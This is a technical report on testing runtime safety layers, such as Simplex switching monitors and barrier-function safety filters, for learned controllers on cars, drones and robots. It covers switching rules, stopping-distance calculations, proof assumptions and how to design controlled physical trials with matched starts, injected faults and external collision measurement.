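# Testing runtime safety layers for learned controllers on physical vehicles

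## What a switching safety layer does and what a test can add to a proof

A runtime safety layer is software that lets an unproven controller drive a vehicle and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when danger is near. Engineers build these layers because the controllers that drive best are often neural networks, and nobody can yet prove much about networks as large as people want to use. Simple controllers are easier to prove things about, but tend to be slow or overcautious. Runtime safety layers belong to a wider family of methods, called runtime assurance, that check and override a system while it operates. The best-known of these methods is the Simplex architecture.

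A Simplex system has three parts. The *learned controller* is trained by machine learning and performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The *fallback controller* is simple, trusted and ideally verified (in this report, "verified" always means that a proof exists). The *switching monitor* decides at each control step, typically many times a second, which controller drives. The monitor and the fallback controller together make up the safety layer. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) repeat a comparison with a driving instructor's car that has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student drives as long as the instructor can still step in.

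A monitor that always picks the fallback controller is safe, but it makes the learned controller pointless. The hard part is to leave the learned controller in charge as much as possible and still take over in time.

### From factory software to neural networks

Simplex is older than the current interest in neural controllers, and its inventors designed it for factories where people were afraid to change the control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes this problem. In one of its anecdotes, a research department improves a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refuses to install the improvement because the last attempt to change the code had brought the whole process down.

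The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. Every copy has the same bugs, so voting doesn't protect against design errors. It also blocks upgrades, because if engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version takes the system down. Sha and his co-authors instead allowed the outputs of an old program and a new one to differ, and judged the new one by its effect on the machinery. They sorted the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states in between, and defined the safety margin as the shortest distance from the operational states to a mishap state.

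In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced a physical inverted pendulum, and members of the audience could rewrite the control software while it ran and put in any bug they liked. According to the paper, the control performance could improve but never degrade. The evidence is anecdotal because the paper doesn't give the number of bugs or attempts, but later trials use much the same set-up of real hardware, hostile inputs and a safety layer that has to handle them.

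*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a step in semiconductor manufacturing. In 2001 Sha turned it into a general principle, "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. If you have a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that hasn't, you can run the fast one, check that its output is in order, and fall back on the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

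Vehicles are harder than sorting because there is usually no way to check that a steering command is correct. A monitor can instead check whether the command leaves the vehicle in a state that the simple controller can still handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has its own elaborate controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the elaborate controller is in use, the aircraft should stay inside the envelope in which the secondary one is stable.

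### One control step

Take a small car with a laser scanner, driving down a corridor. Once per control period, say every 0.05 s, its software does the following:

1. It reads the state: the car's position, heading and speed, and the positions of the obstacles.
2. The learned controller outputs a command, for instance a steering angle and a throttle setting.
3. The monitor predicts the *reachable set*, meaning all the states the car could be in over a short time ahead, given bounds on whatever is uncertain (the exact speed, the grip of the tyres). This is a region and not a single path, and it generally grows with the length of the prediction.
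4. The monitor compares this region with the obstacles. Moving obstacles need reachable sets of their own. Musau and colleagues, who work with a one-tenth-scale racing car, compute an opponent's set on the assumption that it holds its speed and direction over the short horizon.
5. If there is an overlap, the fallback controller drives. Otherwise the learned controller's command goes to the motors.

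Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) state the switching rule exactly in *SOTER*, a programming framework they tried out on drones. Let $s$ be the current state and $\Delta$ the time between two runs of the monitor.

- If the fallback controller is driving and $s \in \phi_{safer}$, the learned controller takes over.
- If the learned controller is driving and $Reach(s, *, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq \phi_{safe}$, the fallback controller takes over.
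- Otherwise nothing changes.

The star stands for any commands, so $Reach(s, *, 2\Delta)$ contains every state the vehicle could reach within two periods, whatever the learned controller does. Applying the rule requires knowing only the range of commands the network can issue. The prediction covers two periods because the monitor runs only once per period, and the fallback controller must be able to act at least once before the vehicle can leave $\phi_{safe}$.

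The proof requires that from any state in $\phi_{safe}$, the fallback controller can keep the vehicle in $\phi_{safe}$ forever. The set therefore contains only *recoverable* states, those from which the fallback controller can still avoid a collision. A car moving at 3 m/s one metre from a wall is outside the set if the fallback controller cannot stop it or steer it away within that metre, even though it is not touching anything.

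The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the fallback controller stayed in charge permanently once it had taken over, which is impractical for a vehicle that has to reach a destination. But if the monitor returns control as soon as the overlap disappears, the learned controller may repeat whatever caused the switch, and the two controllers will alternate rapidly. The condition for returning control is therefore stricter than the condition for keeping it. In SOTER, $\phi_{safer}$ is a smaller set, from which no commands can take the vehicle out of $\phi_{safe}$ within two periods. One version of Phan and colleagues' design simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control only if it triggers no further switch in that time. For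 a simulated rover, they used a simpler condition based on a minimum distance from the switching boundary.

### Why the switch has to come early

A monitor cannot just check whether the next state is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that vehicles have inertia, so by the time this check fails, it may be too late to act. The size of the problem is easy to calculate for a car whose fallback controller only brakes.

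Call the speed $v$, the braking deceleration $a$, the control period $T$, and the delay between the decision to brake and the actual braking $L$. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge now, its next chance to intervene comes $T$ later, and the car will have covered $vT$. It covers another $vL$ before the brakes bite, and then needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. So the learned controller may keep control only if the free distance ahead is greater than

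$$d = v(T + L) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $T = L = 0.05$ s and $a = 2$ m/s², this distance is about 0.71 m at 1.5 m/s and 2.55 m at 3 m/s. Doubling the speed increases the distance by a factor of about 3.6. At 3 m/s the car covers only 0.15 m in one control period, so a monitor that checked only the next state would detect the wall more than two metres too late.

The formula also determines how far ahead the monitor has to predict. To detect a wall 2.55 m away at 3 m/s, the prediction must cover 0.85 s; at 1.5 m/s, about 0.48 s is enough. If someone tunes the horizon to 0.5 s at the lower speed and then drives at 3 m/s, the monitor detects the wall only at 1.5 m, and the car hits it at about 1.9 m/s even though every component works as designed. A fixed horizon of 0.85 s is long enough at 3 m/s, but at 1.5 m/s it makes the monitor take over 1.28 m from the wall, when 0.71 m would have been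 enough. Some of those interventions will be needless because the learned controller would have avoided the wall by itself.

(The formula takes the speed as constant until the brakes bite. If the learned controller could be accelerating at 2 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the distance at 3 m/s rises from 2.55 m to 2.87 m, and a monitor that makes no assumptions about the learned controller has to use the larger number.)

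A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, but the same reasoning applies. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues consider an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a circular airspace. Its fallback controller turns it back towards the centre. They put a warning zone around the zone where the learned controller may fly. The warning zone's width is the distance the aircraft can cover between two checks plus twice the largest turning radius.

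For real vehicles, the set of recoverable states rarely has a simple formula, so engineers compute a cautious approximation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the main reason its errors accumulate. In this "wrapping effect", the software encloses a curved region in a simple shape at every step of the prediction, and each step adds to the excess. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, respond by enlarging the recoverable set during operation. When the learned controller's command would take the vehicle to a state outside the known set, the fallback controller takes over, and the software tries to prove that this state was recoverable after all. If the proof succeeds, the monitor will not interfere there again.

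### Variants

**Black-box Simplex** does not need a verified fallback controller. In Mehmood and colleagues' version, the fallback controller produces a plan at each step, consisting of the learned controller's proposed command followed by commands that should bring the vehicle to safety, for example by pulling over and stopping. The monitor checks the plan by simulation or by computing reachable sets. If the plan passes, the vehicle executes the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the vehicle continues with the last stored plan, which has already passed. The vehicle therefore always has a checked plan to follow, even when both controllers are wrong. The method requires a lot of onboard computation, and its check is only as accurate as the model it uses.

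Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, retrains the learned controller while the fallback controller drives. It uses commands that would have led out of the recoverable set as training examples with a large penalty. On a simulated pendulum, with two different training algorithms, controllers trained instead on the fallback controller's safe substitute commands issued unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. Retraining makes testing harder because the learned controller changes during a trial.

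**Safety filters** do not switch controllers. They change an unsafe command as little as possible. The usual tool is a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

which means that the margin $h$ may shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out, so that it never drops below zero. For the braking car, leaving delays aside, $h$ can be the free distance minus $v^2/(2a)$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a speed of 3 m/s, the filter permits slight acceleration (up to 0.33 m/s²) at 4 m from the wall, demands braking at 1 m/s² at 3 m, and demands the full 2 m/s² at 2.25 m. The intervention comes on gradually where Simplex would switch all at once.

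Jäger and colleagues, who favour Simplex, object that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands chatter and wears out the actuators. They add that for many vehicles the filter has to solve a hard optimisation problem in every control period, and that the problem may have no solution when the brakes or the steering are at their limits. A working $h$ is also hard to find for a nonlinear vehicle with limited actuators. These objections are fair, but Simplex poses a similar difficulty to the last one, because someone has to find the recoverable set.

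### What a safety proof assumes

The proofs behind these designs are mostly short. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor never allows a command that could take it out of the recoverable states before the fallback controller can act, so the vehicle always remains in one of those states. Slagel and colleagues verified this argument by computer, including the return of control to the learned controller. In an example with one drone following another, this showed that the safety claim holds only if the time between the monitor's checks does not exceed a limit. Still, a vehicle with a safety layer is unlikely to crash because of an error in the logic. A false premise is a more likely cause, and nearly every proof needs the same four premises.

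*The model's error stays within known bounds.* Suppose the floor is dusty and the example car brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². At 3 m/s, the monitor lets the car get within 2.55 m of the wall, but it now needs 3.30 m to stop. In the worst case, it hits the wall at 1.5 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it covers only a car that brakes at 2 m/s². Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may also change the vehicle's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

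*The sensing is correct.* Desai and colleagues say they trust the software that estimates the drone's state to be accurate within bounds. Their case study also has no wind and only fixed obstacles known in advance. If the scanner places a wall 0.3 m too far away, the drone has 0.3 m less room to stop than it calculated.

*The computation finishes on time.* At 3 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.15 m during each missed control period. The guarantee depends on the worst-case computation time, which can be much longer than the average. Jäger and colleagues report that their monitor needs 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms in the worst case, which still fits easily into their control period. Sha lists a related requirement, that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part. If the learned controller crashes a computer it shares with the safety layer, the safety layer stops too.

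*The fallback controller is adequate.* Maderbacher and colleagues argue that the original work on Simplex and many recent papers assume a verified fallback controller and correct switching, although these are the hard parts, and that the guarantee is lost if nobody verifies them. Their criticism is fair, because even braking to a halt can be unsafe when another car is close behind.

### What a physical test can add

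A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, which no number of test drives can do. Tests are useful for checking what the proof does not cover.

One use of testing is to check whether the proof's assumptions hold on this particular vehicle. Much of this can be done without a learned controller, by braking fifty times on the actual floor, timing the delay, logging the monitor's computing time, and comparing the estimated position with an external camera system. A single stop at 1.5 m/s² refutes the claim that the car always brakes at 2 m/s² or better, but fifty good stops support the claim only for that floor, those tyres and that state of the battery.

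A test can also show that the layer works when the vehicle needs it. This requires a *demand*, an occasion on which the learned controller, left alone, would have caused a collision or another safety violation. A hundred uneventful laps may be good evidence about the learned controller, but they provide almost none about the layer. Testers therefore often have to create demands themselves, as Desai and colleagues did by injecting bugs into the drone's software. Such tests exercise the whole chain from sensor to brake, so they can also reveal a false assumption that nobody thought to write down.

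Finally, a test can show whether the whole system does better with the layer than without it, which is not guaranteed even when the layer works as designed. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. In 108 runs per method, the car completed its mission about 44% of the time both without a safety layer and with a Simplex layer that guarded against collisions and other immediate driving risks. The layer did respond to those risks, but its safety condition did not cover checkpoints or restricted areas. A proof would not have caught this omission, because a proof concerns the condition as written. The comparison should also include the fallback controller driving alone, because if it is just as safe and nearly as fast, there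 is little reason to put a neural network in the car.

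## Designing the trial: the claim, the measures and the comparison

Before anyone drives a metre, the testers have to decide what they want to be able to claim. Most trials of safety layers aim at one of these claims:

- *The vehicle collides less often with the layer than without it.* The testers have to drive it both ways under the same conditions.
- *The vehicle collides less often than a stated limit*, for instance once per 1,000 km. This needs no comparison, but the driving has to resemble the intended use, and a low limit takes a great deal of driving.
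- *The layer acts correctly on every demand.* The testers can create the demands themselves, so this claim takes the least driving.

Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports another. Suppose a car avoids the wall in 48 of 50 runs in which the testers sabotage its steering commands. This is decent evidence that the layer handles sabotaged steering, but the testers can't use it to calculate a collision rate per kilometre, because nobody knows how often the network steers that badly on its own.

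The testers also need to fix the exact definitions before the first run, including whether brushing a traffic cone counts as a collision and whether it ends the run. Robotics has a poor record of defining such terms consistently. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands controlled by machine learning. Of these, 98 define success, but no two define it in the same way, and only 70 give the number of trials behind a success rate.

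### What to count

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, object to the habit of reporting only a success rate, and ask for several measures that complement it. For a safety layer, the useful ones are these:

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per run, hour or kilometre | Collisions divided by the amount of driving | Near misses, and how hard the vehicle hit |
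| Smallest distance | Closest approach to any obstacle during a run | The speed at that moment |
| Failures on demand | Share of demands that end in a collision or violation although the layer is active | How often demands occur, and collisions the layer causes |
| Needless interventions | Switches to the fallback controller when the learned controller would have stayed safe | Dangers the monitor overlooked |
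| Share of control | Percentage of driving time with the learned controller in charge | Whether the switches came at the right moments |
| Missed deadlines | Share of control periods in which a command arrived late | When the delays happened |
| Loss of speed or task success | Difference from the learned controller driving alone | Crashed runs, if the average leaves them out |

Measuring crashes per hour instead of per kilometre can change which controller appears safer. If one controller takes twice as long per lap as another but crashes equally often per lap, its crash rate per hour is half as high. Laps or kilometres are therefore the fairer unit when one controller is much slower, unless the danger comes from outside the vehicle and accumulates with time, as it does with pedestrians stepping into the road.

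The smallest distance to an obstacle can be measured in every run, so differences show up sooner than with rare collisions. But a car heading towards a wall 0.3 m away has plenty of room to stop at 0.5 m/s and far too little at 3 m/s. Subtracting the stopping distance from the free distance gives a better measure. A larger distance may also reflect only greater caution. In *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020), a simulated drone stayed further from the walls when its monitor checked the next two waypoints instead of one, but that alone doesn't show that it would otherwise have hit them.

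To calculate failures on demand, the testers need the number of demands, and the number of interventions is a poor substitute. Jäger and colleagues drove a wheeled delivery robot round circular tracks, injected faults at random, and counted a violation whenever the robot strayed more than 1 m from its path. They tried three curvatures and three fallback arrangements. Summed over these nine combinations, their results depend heavily on how far ahead the monitor predicts:

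| Prediction horizon | Interventions | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 |

The third row shows 3 failures. The team injected 5 to 10 faults per combination, or 45 to 90 at that horizon, so the failure rate per fault is between 3.3% and 6.7%. Dividing by the 129 interventions instead gives 2.3%, but the layer intervened 25 to 28 times per combination on the gentlest curve, so most of those interventions did not correspond to a separate fault.

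Needless interventions are harder to count, because whether one was needless depends on what would have happened without it. In a simulator, researchers can go back and find out. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESCUE* for monitors that raise an alarm when a robot arm is about to fail at its task. They saved the complete state of the robot and its controller at regular points in 1,562 simulated runs. They then restarted from those states 128,340 times, sometimes letting the controller continue and sometimes making the robot carry out a scripted recovery first. They restarted from each tested state at least four times, because random disturbances mean the same state can lead to success or failure.

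Their results show how few false alarms are acceptable when the response to an alarm is to stop and restart the task. Even a detector that recognises every failure at the outset saves time overall only if it raises false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of the otherwise successful runs. Above that, the unnecessary restarts waste more time than the early stops save. This threshold applies to tasks in which failure only wastes time. If failure means a crash, a vehicle's owner should accept many more false alarms. The response matters as much as the alarm. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a moment when continuing still had a good chance of success. With the scripted recovery as a second option, the number rose to 34. Under other conditions, the same recovery made matters worse.

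Testers cannot return a physical vehicle to an earlier state, but when the learned controller drives alone, they can leave the monitor running with its output disconnected and log when it would have switched. If the run ends safely, the logged switch would have been unnecessary. If the car hits something without a logged switch, the monitor failed to switch when it should have. Only the first logged switch in a run is informative, because a real switch would have changed everything after it.

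Missed demands are the more dangerous error and are worth searching for before the vehicle moves. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a search along the switching boundary in simulation, with the model's parameters varied by 5%. The search found no state that the monitor wrongly accepted, but a sample of states cannot rule one out.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of their value. In the driving simulation by Tsai and Hariri, a monitor that checked only the current state of the mission intervened about 30 times per run without improving on the 44% success rate of the unguarded car. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command intervened about five times per run and raised success to 73%.

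A trial should record when each missed deadline occurs, as well as how many there are. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies*, simulated a quadrotor whose controller solves an optimisation problem every 20 ms. They measured the computing times on a desktop computer and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, then replayed the delays in the simulation. One version of the controller missed 1.5% of its deadlines on the desktop and 1.6% on the Raspberry Pi. The drone completed its flight with the desktop's delays but went out of control with the Raspberry Pi's, because the Raspberry Pi's late commands came just after an abrupt change of target, when timely commands mattered most.

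The number of completed runs should come before speed and accuracy, because a controller that crashes on the difficult starts and finishes only the easy ones will have a misleadingly good average time. The simplest remedy is to compare times only on starts from which every controller finished, and to print the number of crashes next to those times.

### When a layer does more good than harm

A little arithmetic connects these measures. Take runs short enough that each contains at most one demand, and define three probabilities.

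- $d$ is the chance that a run contains a demand. By the definition of a demand, it is also the chance that the learned controller alone would have a collision.
- $f$ is the chance that a demand ends in a collision although the layer is active.
- $c$ is the chance that a run contains no demand and the layer itself causes a collision, for example by braking hard in front of another car.

The chance of a collision with the layer is then

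$$P = d\,f + c.$$

The layer prevents collisions in a fraction $d(1-f)$ of the runs and adds them in a fraction $c$, so it helps when

$$d(1-f) > c.$$

Suppose $d$ is 10%, $f$ is 20% and $c$ is 0.5%. The layer cuts the collision probability from 10% to 2.5%. If a much better network reduces $d$ to 0.5% while $f$ and $c$ stay the same, the car collides in 0.6% of its runs with the layer and 0.5% without it. The same layer is now slightly harmful. A favourable trial result therefore applies only to the particular pair of learned controller and layer tested.

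A trial with only provoked demands therefore cannot show that the layer helps in ordinary driving. It estimates $f$, but the testers set $d$, and $c$ has little chance to appear.

### The 104 hours of SOTER

Desai and colleagues published enough about a stress test of SOTER to try this out. A simulated drone flew between random surveillance points for 104 hours, covering about 1,505 km. On 109 occasions a fallback controller took over and, in the team's judgement, averted a failure. The drone crashed 34 times, which is once every 3.1 hours or 44 km. The unproven controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time. (They were not all learned, since the drone used an off-the-shelf autopilot, but they take the learned controller's place in the calculation.)

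If the 109 averted failures and the 34 crashes are separate events, there were 143 demands, and $f$ is 34/143, or about 24%. If the 109 include the crashes, $f$ is 31%, though that reading fits badly with the team's description of them as avoided failures. Dividing the flight into five-minute runs gives 1,248 runs. If no two demands fall into the same run, $d$ is 11.5% and $d\,f$ is 2.7%. Removing the layer would make the drone safer only if the layer itself caused collisions in more than 8.7% of the runs.

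The 24% figure rests on some generous assumptions. Nobody let the unproven controller continue on those 109 occasions to see whether it would have crashed. SOTER's monitor assumes the worst possible commands, so some interventions were probably needless. If half of them were, $f$ rises to 38%. The 109 interventions also come from several safety layers, which guard the route planner, the flight controller and the battery, so 24% may not be the failure rate of any single layer.

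In all 34 crashes, the monitor switched to the fallback controller, but the computer did not schedule that controller in time for the drone to recover. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would avoid such timing faults, but they left that to future work.

It is also unclear where these crashes belong in the formula. When SOTER's monitor switches, it disables the unproven controller's output, and the drone gets no new commands until the fallback controller runs. In some of the 34 cases the unproven controller might have flown on unharmed, and those crashes would count towards $c$ instead of $d\,f$. The published counts don't show how many, because they include no matching flights without the layer. Even if the layer caused all 34 crashes, it still prevented more than it caused as long as at least 35 of the 109 interventions were necessary. That seems likely, but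 a comparison would have measured it.

### Why the trial needs three arms

A trial of a safety layer needs three arms, or conditions to compare: the learned controller alone, the fallback controller alone, and the two together with the monitor. Testing the learned controller alone gives an estimate of $d$, and testing the combination gives an estimate of $d\,f + c$. Testing the fallback controller alone shows whether the learned controller is worth having.

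Desai and colleagues timed a drone on a course of waypoints. It took 10 seconds on average with the unsafe controller, 24 seconds with the fallback controller and 14 seconds with the combination of the two. The safety layer therefore added 4 seconds to the unsafe controller's time but kept 10 of the 14 seconds that controller saves over the fallback. The team gave no crash counts for these flights, so readers can't weigh the added time against any gain in safety.

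Judging by the times, the fallback controller's share of control also depends on the route, so the figure means little without a description of the route. If each controller flew at its usual pace within the combination, the fallback controller covered about 29% of the course and was in charge for about half of the time. In the 104-hour simulation, it was in charge for less than 4% of the time.

A trial with only two arms can be badly misleading, as a simulation of search-and-rescue robots shows. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) compared several controllers on the same 250 simulated maps. The fallback controller was a planner that calculates several moves ahead and keeps a margin for disturbances. The study also tested the planner without this margin.

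| Controller | Completed searches | Collisions per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned alone | 43% | 117.7 | 12 ms |
| Learned with safety layer | 30% | 0 | 40 ms |
| Fallback alone | 36% | 0 | 129 ms |
| Planner without margin | 94% | 0.2 | 274 ms |

The layer removed every collision (first two rows), but the fallback controller alone also had none and completed slightly more searches (third row). The learned controller contributed faster decisions and a somewhat wider search (64% of the area instead of 57%). The method in the last row seems preferable to either of them on these maps, unless 274 ms per decision is too slow. The layer replaced about 37% of the learned controller's commands. When Dimša and colleagues added a rule that permanently hands control to the fallback controller after 40 steps without progress, the completion rate rose to 40%. But the fallback controller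 then supplied about 65% of the commands, so it is doubtful whether the result is still useful evidence about the learned controller.

Without a learned-only arm, it is hard to tell whether the safety layer prevented any violations. Jäger and colleagues finished their trial with three runs on an urban track, in which a neural network drove and the layer guarded it. The robot never strayed more than 0.42 m from its path, and the layer intervened briefly about once per run (not counting activations at the start and end, which the team attributed to discontinuities). The combination performed well, but the team did no runs with the unguarded network, so the trial doesn't show whether the network alone would have exceeded the 1 m limit.

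Each arm of the trial also deserves equal care. When Dao and colleagues compared four quadrotor controllers with their original settings, one came last, with a mean error of 1.1 m. After each controller had received the same search over twelve candidate settings, the same one came first, with 0.12 m, although on fresh test conditions its lead over the runner-up depended on a wider search range for one of its settings. A team that spends months on its network and an afternoon on the fallback controller will learn little from seeing the combination beat the fallback controller.

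The fallback-only arm does not test recovery. When the fallback controller drives alone, it stays in the calm situations its own driving creates. In the combination, it takes over the car at full speed near a wall. Good results in its own arm are therefore no substitute for testing it on such demands.

### Matching the starts and shuffling the order

Physical conditions drift as batteries run down, tyres pick up dust and people move lamps. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from practice, cites a case in which a controller succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and then, after an unrelated change in the laboratory, in none of 8 attempts from identical starting conditions. If the team had tested one arm of a trial before the change and the other after it, they would have found a large but spurious difference between the two.

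The remedy is to run the trial in blocks. The testers choose a starting condition and run every arm of the trial from it before moving on to the next. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study with a pair of robot arms, the order within each block is random and the operator does not know which controller is running. *Mulligan* uses anonymous labels and reshuffles them for every starting condition, so the operator cannot learn over the day which label belongs to the worse controller.

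A car trial with three arms has six possible orders. With 30 starting conditions, each order can occur five times, for a total of 90 runs. Within a block, the testers should match everything they can set, including position, heading, speed, obstacle layout, battery charge, and the moment and type of any injected fault. Randomizing the order spreads the factors they cannot match, such as sensor noise, fairly across the arms. Blinding is more difficult than in tests of robot arms, because anyone can see the car moving very slowly under its fallback controller. The person who judges the recordings can still work without being told which arm each one shows, and a contact switch on the bumper can record contact without human judgment.

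Some starting conditions will be impossible to reproduce, and the testers need a rule for handling them before they see the results. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restored each layout from photographs and, before scoring, dropped five blocks whose layouts could not be reproduced reliably, which left 28 blocks and 420 trials. Dropping them after scoring would have left readers to trust that the results had not influenced the choice.

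The scenarios should also be fixed in advance, and they should be new. Dao and colleagues fixed and time-stamped their protocol and recorded a digital fingerprint of the chosen settings before the evaluation. But they had already looked at the 50 test conditions while developing the benchmark, so they drew 50 new ones. One controller that had completed all of the original 50 flights failed in 2 of the new 50. Chance could easily explain this difference, but it is also a reason not to read much into a perfect score.

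Matching has a limit because each controller in a physical trial usually comes from a single training run, as *Mulligan* notes about its own results. The variation between trials then shows how that one network behaves from different starts. Another network, trained the same way with a different random seed, may produce different demands.

### Provoking demands

Testers can create demands by corrupting the learned controller's commands. In their idealised simulations, Jäger and colleagues reversed a sound controller's turning command for three seconds, which reliably sends the robot the wrong way. Testers can also introduce faults further upstream, as Desai and colleagues did with bugs that made the route planner sometimes plan a path through an obstacle. Or they can use a controller that is unfit from the start, such as Shivakumar and colleagues' planner, which had no information about where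 the walls were. For a neural network, a version saved halfway through training is a convenient choice, and its mistakes probably resemble those of the finished network more than a reversed steering command does.

Tsai and Hariri describe each fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the danger it is expected to cause. The same description is useful when planning a physical trial. If all the faults are sudden and severe, the trial covers only the kind that is easiest for a monitor to detect. A steering error that grows by half a degree per second may carry the car much closer to the wall before the monitor's prediction changes. Fault timing should be random, or the testers will end up with a safety layer tuned to faults in the middle of a straight.

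An injected fault counts as a demand only if the car would have crashed without the layer. Suppose the testers inject 50 faults, one per run, and the car without the layer crashes in 40 runs. With the layer, it crashes in 4 of those 40. Then $f$ is 4 in 40, or 10%. The other 10 faults are excluded because they were harmless, and any intervention in those runs was needless. Runs without faults also belong in the programme, because they are the best chance to observe needless interventions and collisions caused by the layer.

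Multiplying $f$ by the natural frequency of demands gives an estimate of the collision rate from such a trial. If ordinary driving produces one demand per 200 km and $f$ is 10%, the layer should fail about once per 2,000 km. This assumes that natural demands are as difficult as the injected ones. That assumption is the weakest step in the calculation, and injecting more faults cannot strengthen it.

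### Measuring collisions from outside

The trial should not rely on the vehicle's own sensors to determine whether a collision occurred. If the scanner places walls too far away, the log will show ample clearance at the moment of impact. The monitor and the score would share the same error, and the trial would not reveal it. Abuelsamen describes a related problem in a study of robot hands, where the testers measured the remaining error when the controller predicted that it had reached the goal and stopped, so the controller's own prediction affected its result.

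For small vehicles, an external camera system can track the position, and contact switches or an accelerometer can register the impact. These need the same clock as the vehicle's log. At 3 m/s, an offset of 50 ms between the clocks shifts the position by 0.15 m, enough to make a switch between controllers appear on the wrong side of the boundary. The operator can help align the records by triggering a visible flash and a log entry together at the start of each run. A foam wall lets the testers run the learned controller unguarded without wrecking the car, and record real contacts instead of estimating them.

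### Scoring runs that a person stops

Larger vehicles usually have a person with a stop button, who stops the runs that look most dangerous. Leaving those runs out of the analysis makes every arm of the trial look safer than it is, and the bias is largest for the least safe arm.

In the trials described in *Rho* (2026), which concern robots that handle objects, a run counts as a success only if the robot finishes without human help, and the operator may not correct it during a scored run. This works well for task success. For collisions it is too crude, because a nervous operator could ruin the record of a safe controller. A better solution is to report both extremes. Suppose each arm has 100 runs:

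| Arm | Collisions | Stopped runs | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned alone | 20 | 15 | 20% | 35% |
| With safety layer | 3 | 7 | 3% | 10% |

Even if every stopped run with the layer would have ended in a collision and no stopped run without it would have, the collision rate is still lower with the layer, at 10% against 20%. If the two ranges of possible collision rates overlapped, the result would depend on guesses about how the stopped runs would have ended, and the testers would need to say so.

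The operator should also have a fixed criterion for stopping the vehicle, such as a line on the floor or a minimum time to impact, and should not know which arm of the trial is running. An operator who knows that the layer is off will press the stop button sooner. If a laboratory protects its drones with a second safety filter underneath the layer it is testing, it should record that filter's interventions in the same way as the operator's, since each one also hides what would have happened without it.

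### The fallback policy can change the winner

The choice of fallback controller can reverse the trial's result, as Dao and colleagues demonstrated with their simulated quadrotor. They use "fallback" slightly differently, to mean the command that the drone uses when the optimiser finds no acceptable solution, rather than when a collision is predicted. They compared a raw policy, which applies a simple linear controller's command unchanged, with a projected policy, which first moves that command to the nearest one within the limits on thrust and on the change per step.

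The test was brutal. The target jumped by 2.9 m in an instant, and the drone had to follow. The team tried four versions of the main controller with each policy, first with normal motors and then with weakened ones. The numbers show how many of the four versions completed the flight:

| Maximum thrust | Raw fallback | Projected fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (2.6 times the weight) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
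| Reduced (1.1 times the weight) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

With strong motors, the raw policy's large corrections seem to let the drone recover, while the projected policy's corrections are too small because they stay within the same limits that made the optimiser fail. With weak motors, the large corrections require more thrust than the rotors can produce, and the drone tips over. This explanation fits the logs, but the experiment could not isolate the cause.

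Suppose someone uses the same set-up to compare two main controllers, one that accounts for motor lag and one that ignores it. Both are given the target's future course. With weak motors and the projected policy, the controller that accounts for lag completes the flight and the other crashes, so the first looks clearly better. With weak motors and the raw policy, both crash, so neither looks better. With normal motors and the raw policy, both finish, and the controller that ignores lag is slightly more accurate.

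Each of these results comes from a single simulated flight, so the counts are not success rates. Near the edge of stability, even rounding differences between two computers were enough to move one crash from 4.36 to 3.30 seconds. The contrast between four and none with normal motors is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single manoeuvre.

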